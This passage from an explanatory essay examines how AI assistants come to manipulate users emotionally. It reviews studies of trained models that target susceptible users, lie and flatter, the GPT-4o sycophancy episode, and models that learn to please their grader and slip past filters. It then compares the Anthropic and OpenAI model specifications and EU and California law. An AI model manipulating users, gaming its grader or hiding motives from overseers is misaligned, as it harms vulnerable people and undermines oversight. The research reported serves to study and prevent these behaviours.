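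Not all of this is clearly manipulation. The users in the therapy-style conversations already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the assistant may have been flattering them without changing what they did. The conversations about risky choices are a better example of manipulation. The assistant earned more approval when users took the harmful step, so its influence on them helps to explain its behaviour, which Pepp and colleagues require for manipulation. But this set-up is unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated users who took the harmful step went on to have a good experience.

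Most people who ask for help with an addiction wouldn't approve of an assistant encouraging it, so the researchers reduced the share of users in the therapy-style talks who would. Even when that share was only 2%, the assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their addictions and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they didn't mention gullibility. An assistant trained this way might send reply C to Maya if she had told it how much she relied on it, and reply A to someone more guarded.

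The researchers chose these situations because they expected trouble, and they wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad replies. The experiment therefore shows what training does when harmful replies earn approval, but not how often real people approve of them. The models were small, though the same behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiment gives no evidence about dependence that builds up over weeks.

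Models can mislead real people in a similar way. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince raters that wrong answers were right. But paid raters are harder to target individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

### Why the fixes partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful encouragement in the therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

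The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the travel bookings, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but it then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a small example of the "Nearest Unblocked Strategy" that Byrnes describes. In the therapy-style talks, the filter model could recognise harmful replies well enough, but the assistant still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

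Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal manipulation. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful motive. The researchers had not trained the model on such notes, so they suspect that it had absorbed the justifications it gave to users. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A note that expresses concern for Maya is therefore weak evidence that concern produced the reply.

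### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

In April 2025, OpenAI's training of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went wrong and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and the change was clear by Sunday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff changed its standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

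OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined badly. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens generally. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, adds that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

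This is good evidence that a developer can make a model manipulate people's feelings, or come close to it, without meaning to. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't describe testing each one separately. The problem was foreseeable, since staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted the model to make people angrier.

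OpenAI's tests failed in several ways. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet made it part of the launch process. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of signal that the new reward used, so it was badly suited to detecting replies that people liked too much. Some expert testers sensed that the model was slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

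### Learning to please the grader

Reply B could become common simply because the model has a habit of repeating a phrase that used to earn approval. A model might instead learn a more general strategy of working out what will earn a high score and producing that. The score comes from a grader, which is often another program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-meaning one as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

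The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

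| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about its grader thus made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. In 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use.

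The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Coding tasks also don't show how a model behaves with a grieving person. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat rely on simpler habits of pleasing the user.

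If a model learned to please graders in emotional conversations, it would be harder to predict from its past behaviour. It might comfort Maya well while it believed graders valued her sleep, then start pleading once it believed they valued long conversations. It would also tend to do well in tests, because it would treat a test as another grader. Some models in the study recognised stated preferences as a trap and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted. The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this problem.

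Other work tries to predict which traits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be how strongly a reply shows some trait and *w* how strongly training favours that reply. The change in the average level of the trait is then

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term, selection, is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. The second covers changes in the trait itself as training passes it on. For the invented farewells, the first term gives the same initial step as before, from 10% to 10.9%. The paper tested the equation on features inside a model that was learning to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but the size and course of the change varied. A developer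 could likewise check before training whether pleading replies earn more approval and, if so, expect them to become more common.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait rather than argue about it in general terms. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, whereas pleading with a user to stay helps only in conversation. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

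A possible remedy is to reward good traits directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI study whether training a model to be truthful, fair and aware of risk in realistic situations, from areas such as health and education, also improves its behaviour in situations outside the training. Rewarding truthfulness should penalise "I'll miss you" if the grader notices that the claim is probably false. But a reward-seeking model might learn only that graders currently like truthfulness.

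### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., March 2026) is the largest of these studies to test manipulation on people. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one on each of three subjects (public policy, investing and health) in each of three countries: the United States (3,749 participants), Britain (3,590) and India (2,762).

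Each person first rated their view from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two invented food supplements was better. A third then read cards that argued for one side. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, it had instructions not to deceive people or invent facts, with no mention of the cues.

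Afterwards people rated their view again and had two chances to act on it. The first was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the second, they could donate part of their bonus for participating, invest it or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The petitions, charities and funds were also fictional, as the researchers explained at the end.

The researchers used another language model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They had validated this checker only for public policy, so they report cue rates only for that subject. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

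The table shows where the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investing | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both versions of Gemini beat the cards | Gemini told to use cues did best, then Gemini without that instruction, then the cards | Gemini without the instruction did worse than the cards |
| View switched sides | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Gemini told to use cues beat the other two |
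| Action without money | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Action with money | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference |

Gemini was weakest on health, partly because the cards there worked unusually well. They were reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards. People also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training on medical topics. Results in India usually differed from those in the two Western countries. Indian participants were more willing to act on health and policy, even though their existing views strengthened less. A developer who tested only British people on investments would therefore have learned little about the model's effects on other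 topics or in other countries.

### Why more cues did not bring more influence

On public policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue, but the two versions of Gemini were about equally successful. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when their conversations contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to when they contained attacks on other people or remarks that made them doubt their surroundings.

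One explanation is that ordinary persuasion caused most of the changes of mind. Both versions could offer arguments and facts, and the measures of success count every change of mind, whatever its cause. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy for this reason. Guilt and fear may also have backfired because people noticed the pressure, or Gemini may have turned to them when someone was already resisting. The correlations, which the researchers treat as exploratory, can't separate these possibilities.

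Cue rates are still useful. If the process itself wrongs people, as Akbulut and colleagues hold, a guilt appeal is objectionable even when it fails, much as a lie is when nobody believes it. But a developer can't assume that halving the number of cues halves their effect on people.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. In its experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics that included feeling lonely and having nobody to talk to. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person dependent on it, or helpful. The researchers ran several existing tools for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion on the transcripts, and the tools' results had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The best of these tools, a general rating of how persuasive the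 conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Asking a language model directly how much the person's belief would change worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but the average error was still 14 to 17 points out of 100.

These results seem to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that live warnings about manipulative tactics greatly reduced how much people changed their beliefs. If the tactics hardly predict belief change, such a large benefit from pointing them out would be surprising. But the warnings also named the hidden aims that the tactics might serve, and the first warning said that the chatbot could be manipulative. That may have made people more careful about everything the chatbot wrote, including its ordinary arguments.

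For Maya, the main limitation of the Google DeepMind study is that Gemini had a hidden goal. Even the version without instructions to use cues had the goal of winning people over, so 8.8% isn't the rate at which Gemini manipulates someone who just wants comfort. That rate might be lower, because the model has nothing to argue for, or higher, because people in distress give it more chances to use guilt and fear. To find out, researchers would need conversations in which the model has no assigned side. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health and companionship among the settings still to be studied.

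### Simulated users

Testing on vulnerable people is slow and can hurt them, so many researchers have language models play the users. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 situations in which a person asks for help, 200 of them involving emotional support. Thirteen models each played the assistant in every situation, for four exchanges. GPT-4o played the person, and a version of GPT-4o also judged the conversations, scoring 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10. The judge could read the assistant's written reasoning, which the simulated person couldn't see.

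Four models had average total scores above 30 out of 150: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is about as capable and scored lower, so greater capability doesn't necessarily mean more manipulation. Conversations about emotional support were not among the worst overall, but they contained the most flattery and encouragement of dependence. As in the Google DeepMind study, the assistants had a hidden objective, so these scores don't measure unprompted behaviour either.

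*CogManip* found that simulated people resisted much less when there was more manipulation (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail had the strongest link to lower resistance of any strategy. Real people, by contrast, were less likely to be won over in conversations with appeals to guilt. One reason for the difference is that Yue and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and type of situation before correlating them, which removes the variation between individual conversations. Another is that closely related models played the person and judged the outcome, and they may portray victims in the same way. When a simulated user gives in to emotional blackmail, the result shows how GPT-4o portrays people in that situation.

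Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used manipulative cues more often with simulated participants than with human ones. Tests with simulated users therefore can't establish how often manipulation happens in real life or how much harm it does, but they are good for comparing models under identical conditions and for trying situations too dangerous for volunteers.

Testers can also miss a habit completely if they are the wrong kind of user. In the 2024 experiments, models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. As an invented example, suppose an assistant pleaded with users to stay in 1% of farewells before training. After training, the rate is still 1% for most users but 90% for the most dependent 2%, so the overall rate rises only to 2.8%. In 200 random farewells, a tester would expect about two pleas before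 training and six after, a difference that could well be chance. In 200 farewells with dependent users, the tester would expect two before and 180 after. A better test would give the assistant pairs of users who write the same messages but differ in how lonely or dependent they seem.

### Real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of the hidden goal, because nobody has told the model to win an argument. Anthropic used such records to look for sycophancy in requests for personal guidance. It found far more in conversations about relationships than in the rest, which a test on policy or investments wouldn't have shown. With so many conversations, a company can also find habits in the model that affect only a few people, if it looks at those people separately.

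Such records seldom show what happened after the person closed the app, so a company can see that Maya stayed until three but not whether she was glad of it the next day. They also don't show what she would have done after a different reply. If people who receive reply B stay longer, that may be because the assistant pleads more with people who were going to stay anyway. A classifier that marks the conversations can also be wrong, and it has only the user's side of a quarrel, just as the assistant did.

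Searching real conversations has different weaknesses from running experiments, so a company could combine the two methods. It could search for a suspicious habit, such as pleading with people who have mentioned being alone, to find out how common it is, and then test the habit's effects on consenting volunteers.

### What the wording can't show

Even a perfect record of Maya's conversation might not show whether the assistant manipulated her. Most of the cues on these lists are ambiguous in the same way as Klenk's example, "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. An assistant is right to appeal to fear by telling a man with chest pain that he could die if he doesn't call an ambulance. A tool that counts appeals to fear would flag this reply but might not flag reply D.

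Some of this difficulty comes from missing context. For example, a checker needs to know the facts to tell whether urgency is false. But on Klenk's account, two replies with the same wording and context could still differ in whether they are manipulative, because one exists partly to show the person a reason and the other doesn't. No one could find that difference by reading transcripts. On the effect view this doesn't matter, because it is enough to measure what the replies do to people. Anyone who accepts the intention view or the explanation view should treat a high cue rate as a reason to investigate further.

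The investigation could borrow Højmark and colleagues' method. A developer would teach one copy of Maya's assistant that its grader rewards long conversations, and another that its grader rewards people getting to bed when they mean to. If only the first copy's farewell includes a plea to stay, the plea depends on what the copy has learned will earn a reward, which is close to an intention in Carroll and colleagues' functional sense. If both farewells include the plea, it is more like a reflex. That would be evidence against an intention, but the assistant could still count as manipulative on the explanation view, because training may have reinforced the reflex for keeping people talking.

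Outsiders can do little of this testing alone. They can send an assistant thousands of farewells, but they don't have the earlier versions of the model or the reward signals. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could often recognise the harmful replies when it read conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has the training conversations.

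## What developers' specifications and laws can require

Outsiders can't see most of a model's training, but they can read the rules its developer publishes. Two of the most detailed sets are *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Neither company commits to one of the four views of manipulation. Each document mixes rules that fit different views, so a reply to Maya can satisfy one rule and break another.

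### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their "psychological weaknesses", and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". The second condition is close to the test that a feeling should fit the facts and bear on the decision, which replies B and C both fail. Neither condition mentions Claude's intent, so an unplanned habit can violate both. The rule is therefore closest to Barnhill's version of the effect view, although the ban on exploiting weaknesses would also fit on a sceptic's list of tactics.

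Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test works well for deliberate manipulation but less well for habits, because Claude may not know why it came to use a phrase often and so may have nothing to feel uncomfortable about. The models that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always described their harmful encouragement as good for the user.

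The constitution judges reliance by the effect view's standard, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. Claude can comfort someone who relies on it for emotional support, but it should also care whether the person has other support. Reply A does both in one sentence. Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is engaging.

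The constitution rules out even white lies, which is a stricter standard of honesty than most people expect of their friends. Claude may choose what to emphasise with a grieving person, but it may not use true statements to create a false impression. The reply that left the widower believing his wife had felt no pain would break this rule. Claude could instead offer to go through the hospital notes with him.

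Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to setting strict rules. It thinks clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would be so harmful that people need to be able to predict and check what the model does. A clingy farewell rarely does that much harm, so Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't list farewells that Claude must avoid. Relying on judgement lets Claude recognise that leaving a story unfinished at a user's bedtime is as bad as making the user feel guilty for leaving. It also means that two people who read the same transcript may disagree about whether Claude broke a rule.

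### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI organised the current Model Spec: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

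The document also contains what OpenAI calls red lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found them unchanged from the previous version, in which OpenAI (2025) states that it will not allow its models "to be used for" targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. This wording suggests a person, such as a propagandist, using a model to manipulate others. If reply B is an accident of training, nobody is using the model to manipulate Maya when it pleads with her, so it is unclear whether the red line applies.

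Another rule in the 2025 version, that the assistant may not adopt goals of its own, fits the intention view almost exactly. OpenAI's examples of forbidden goals include earning revenue for the company and avoiding shutdown. In one case, a user who is short of money asks whether to upgrade from the free plan. The assistant should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. A model that reasoned that it should keep the user talking because subscriptions depend on it would break this rule, but one that writes "I'll miss you" by reflex would not, because it has adopted no goal.

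OpenAI's rules on dependence rely less on intention. Their October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Reply C disparages Maya's friends, so it breaks this rule whatever caused it. On sycophancy, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely object when a request goes against the user's interests, but respects the user's final decision.

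The 2026 version comes closer to the effect view. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It asks GPT to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more deliberately. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions consist of the same two things, information and time. OpenAI lets GPT mention what the user may be overlooking, but says it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

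The limit matters when Maya asks for something she may regret. Suppose she writes, "Keep me company until three, I can't face the bedroom." An assistant that enforced its prediction of her later judgment would refuse, because she has work in the morning. OpenAI's wording would allow the assistant to remind her of the early start, ask whether lying down with the radio on might help, and then keep talking if she still wanted to.

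Two of Mowshowitz's complaints about the revision bear on emotional support. OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity when it cut its guidance on style, and he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. He also thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now follow users' preferences more closely. That may bring back the problem with approval for lonely people, who may prefer a style at 1 a.m. that keeps them up.

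Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the document. Such tests can show whether a model obeys a written rule in the situations the testers thought of, but if the rule doesn't mention clingy farewells, the testers have no reason to test for them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions, has covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. It addresses models powerful enough for someone to misuse them to change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Watching for this is sensible, but an assistant could send reply B every night for years without coming near the framework's threshold.

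### Four draft rules

A specification that followed a single view would be easier to interpret than these documents. It might contain one of the following rules:

- **Intention rule:** Never try to influence a user for any purpose except helping them.
- **Effect rule:** Never reply in a way that tends to move users away from what they would believe or choose under semi-ideal conditions.
- **Explanation rule:** Never reward or keep a habit because of its hold on users, if that hold works against what they would endorse.
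- **List rule:** Never use guilt appeals, false urgency, claims to miss the user, groundless promises or disparaging remarks about the user's friends.

The intention, effect and list rules are instructions to a model. The explanation rule has to be an instruction to the developer, because a model doesn't choose its own rewards and can't remember how it acquired a habit. The table shows how each rule would treat Maya's four replies if nobody had planned them.

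| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | allowed | allowed, unless the system itself aims to keep her | allowed, unless the system itself aims to mislead her | allowed |
| Effect | allowed | forbidden if people tend to regret staying | forbidden | allowed |
| Explanation | allowed | forbidden if it spread by making people stay | forbidden if it spread because false hope won approval | allowed |
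| List | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |

The intention rule does not prohibit replies that influence people without anyone intending it. It is still worth having because an AI agent that plans its work could adopt an aim such as keeping users engaged, and the rule forbids such an aim even before it causes harm.

The effect rule identifies the harmful replies, but someone has to measure the effects. Anthropic's scheme for rating conversations could help. It rates how far a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and it also records circumstances that make such distortion worse, including attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Validating a questionable belief falls in the middle of the scale for beliefs, and confirming a delusion falls at the top. Reply C would therefore get a middling score for beliefs. Reply B would get a low one because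 it contains almost no claims about the world, but it might score higher on actions. Maya's recent break-up would add to the concern in both cases.

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone, so they don't replace asking people the next day. But they show that the effect rule needs a threshold. Anthropic distinguishes a person who asks "should I send this now?" from one who hands every decision to the assistant. The rule needs to allow the first kind of reliance, because the assistant would be useless without it, while still covering the second person's loss of independence.

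The explanation rule may treat the same farewell differently in two companies' products, which is awkward for Maya but reasonable for a rule about what developers should reward. A more serious gap is that the rule doesn't adequately cover habits a model inherits from its training data. If the false hope in reply C came from that data, the rule gives the company no reason to remove it even after somebody notices it, unless the company is keeping it because of its influence on people.

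A rule that lists forbidden tactics is the easiest to check, and a company could apply it to a million transcripts overnight. But it would miss a message like "Stay a little longer, it's only one o'clock," which uses none of those tactics. It also forbids too much, since it would stop an assistant from playing a jealous lover for someone who is writing a play.

All four rules allow reply D. A developer who cared only about avoiding manipulation could comply most easily by making the assistant cold. A specification therefore also needs to require the assistant to notice how the person is doing. OpenAI's value of care or Anthropic's emphasis on the user's wellbeing could supply this requirement.

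### A companion that is sad at goodbyes

Operators complicate this. Suppose an operator builds a companion called Sam, with standing instructions that say Sam loves the user's company and is sad when they leave. Users choose Sam from a menu and know Sam is a character. One night Maya, one of Sam's users, types, "I should go to bed."

Under the intention rule, an instruction is judged by why the operator wrote it. One operator may tell a companion character to be sad at goodbyes because a character that never minds them would be less believable. Another may write the same instruction after noticing that sad characters sell more subscriptions. The model that receives the instruction cannot tell which reason the operator had.

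The effect rule gives different answers for different users, because someone who enjoys the story may endorse Sam's sadness while Maya may regret the lost sleep. The explanation rule would allow the sadness if it was there only because the operator wanted a believable character, but not if the operator had tested ten personalities and kept the one that people found hardest to leave. The list rule must either forbid Sam's sadness or make an exception for fiction, and a broad exception would also allow most of the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

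Anthropic lets operators give Claude a persona but doesn't let them turn it against the interests of the people it talks to, for instance by exploiting their emotions. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models "broad latitude" because it trusts competition to discourage overly restrictive rules for users. Competition is less likely to discourage clingy companions, since De Freitas and colleagues found that the most effective farewell tactic didn't make people more inclined to quit. However, OpenAI introduced its section on real-world ties at the highest level of authority, which operators can't override.

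A workable rule under both documents would let Sam show sadness at saying goodbye but not use it to keep Maya talking. Sam could say that the evening went too quickly, then wish her good night. Sam couldn't ask her to stay, ask whether she still cares, or grow sadder each time she tries to leave. This rule isn't perfectly safe, because some people will stay on the phone with a sad friend even if the friend doesn't ask them to.

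OpenAI has set stricter rules for teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version that the company automatically assigns to users who say they are between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18. Fortune (2026) reports that this version may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user or that it experiences emotions. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune that staff had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot. The rules forbid specific cues, but OpenAI chose those cues for their likely effect.

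If Maya were 16, this rule would forbid "I'll miss you", whatever its origin. It would still allow "It's only one o'clock", because that expresses no feeling. Applying the same ban to adults would protect some of them but also take away a kind of fiction that others have knowingly chosen.

### Why a rule about replies doesn't govern training

A sales manager can tell staff never to pressure customers and still pay them by the sale. The instruction governs what staff do but doesn't change what the company pays for, so even if they all mean to obey, those who push a little harder earn more and stay longer, and new colleagues learn from them.

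A specification has more influence than the manager's instruction because developers use it in training. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. Claude helps to write training material from it, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. A rule about farewells can therefore reduce the reward for a bad farewell, if the person or model ranking the replies recognises it as bad.

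The earlier example of how reply B might spread shows both the strength and the limit of this. Users approved of reply B in 66% of cases and reply A in 60%. Suppose that a grader now checks each reply against the rules and gives no reward to any plea it catches. If it catches a share *d* of the pleas, the plea becomes more common only if

66 × (1 − *d*) > 60,

which means that *d* must be below about 9%. A grader that caught just one plea in ten would be enough to make reply B die out.

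But suppose a different tactic, breaking off in the middle of a story, wins the same 66% approval and the grader catches it only 5% of the time. Its average reward is then 62.7, still above 60. Its odds grow by 4.5% each round, so if it starts at 10% of farewells, it accounts for more than half of them by round 50. The assistant still keeps people up, even though the rule against pleading has worked perfectly. As long as the developer rewards approval at the moment of leaving, training will keep reinforcing tactics that win approval and get past the grader.

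A grader that reads one conversation at a time also misses what happens across many. If a hundred kind replies each follow every rule, the grader will pass them all, even if the person receiving them has stopped calling her friends by the end of the year.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o fits this account. The Model Spec had included a rule against sycophancy since February 2025, but OpenAI released the sycophantic update that April. Afterwards OpenAI said it would refine its core training techniques and the model's standing instructions, rather than just restate the rule. OpenAI also acknowledges in the Model Spec that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk.

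Anthropic treats its constitution for Claude as the "final authority". *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and colleagues describes an aim to keep any other training Claude receives consistent with the document's letter and spirit. If followed strictly, this aim would forbid rewarding long conversations, because such a reward conflicts with the passage on engagement. It doesn't prevent unintended effects, however. Rewarding empathy is consistent with the constitution, but Anthropic suspects that training for empathy contributes to Claude's sycophancy about relationships. The commitment is also limited, because Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit the document.

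A rule written for training could be more specific. It might forbid any reward that increases the longer people stay after saying they want to leave. It might also require the developer to compare users' approval during a conversation with their approval the next day, and to do this separately for users who seem lonely. The developer would have to keep records of both. Unlike a rule about farewells, these requirements wouldn't depend on anyone predicting the system's next manipulative tactic.

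Publishing a specification also matters to the intention view because, as Anthropic observes, it lets people tell which of a model's behaviours the company intended. If Claude pleads with Maya, she can see from the constitution that Anthropic didn't want it to. The constitution therefore counts against a charge of scheming, but it also gives her a standard that the company has failed to meet and makes it harder for the company to call the plea harmless.

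### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act turns a similar standard into law. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or techniques that people can't consciously perceive, "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The ban covers a technique only if it appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

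The word "purposefully" fits the intention view and "effect" fits the effect view, so the text seems both to require a purpose and not to require one. The Act's introductory recitals partly resolve this by explaining that the provider need not have intended the harm. They make an allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control that the provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen. A habit acquired in training doesn't fit that allowance, because it is part of the system and, by now, not very hard to foresee.

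The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further, interpreting purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed to undermine a person's free choice or that "objectively aim" to do so. They also recognise that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because manipulating people can earn it better human feedback, even if no human intended this. An objective aim that nobody has in mind is very similar to what Klenk calls a function, so on this reading the law is closer to the explanation view than its wording suggests. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could read "purposefully" more strictly.

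Reply B would almost certainly be lawful under Article 5, even on the broad reading, because an hour or two of lost sleep is hardly significant harm. Reply C may cause significant harm if it tends to make people in Maya's position cut off their friends or turn down a job in another city to wait for an ex. The recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, which would help Article 5 cover dependence that builds up over months. Somebody would still have to show that the assistant, and not the break-up, caused those decisions.

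Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the Commission's guidelines, loneliness doesn't count as such a situation because anybody can be lonely. A lonely adult therefore has to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which has more demanding conditions. The exclusion makes some sense because almost every product that offers company appeals to lonely people, but loneliness is also the weakness that a clingy AI companion is most likely to exploit.

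The main objection to the threshold is that it overlooks small harms to very many people. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, one plea to stay kept each person 26 seconds longer. Over ten million goodbyes, that would add up to more than eight years, though no individual would have suffered significant harm. But a ban with such heavy fines and no threshold would threaten ordinary advertising and much harmless comfort.

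An older European law may suit small harms better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids misleading or aggressive practices likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and it doesn't require proof of intent. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, deciding to keep using a service is a transactional decision. A regulator could therefore argue that a false "I'll miss you" on a commercial app misleads people into staying, without having to prove serious harm. But the directive is about traders and consumers, so it would be less suited to a free assistant run by a charity.

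### California's companion chatbot law

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that remembers Maya and comforts her may well be covered, although nobody sells it as a companion.

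The law requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. The operator must also have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep sexual content from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

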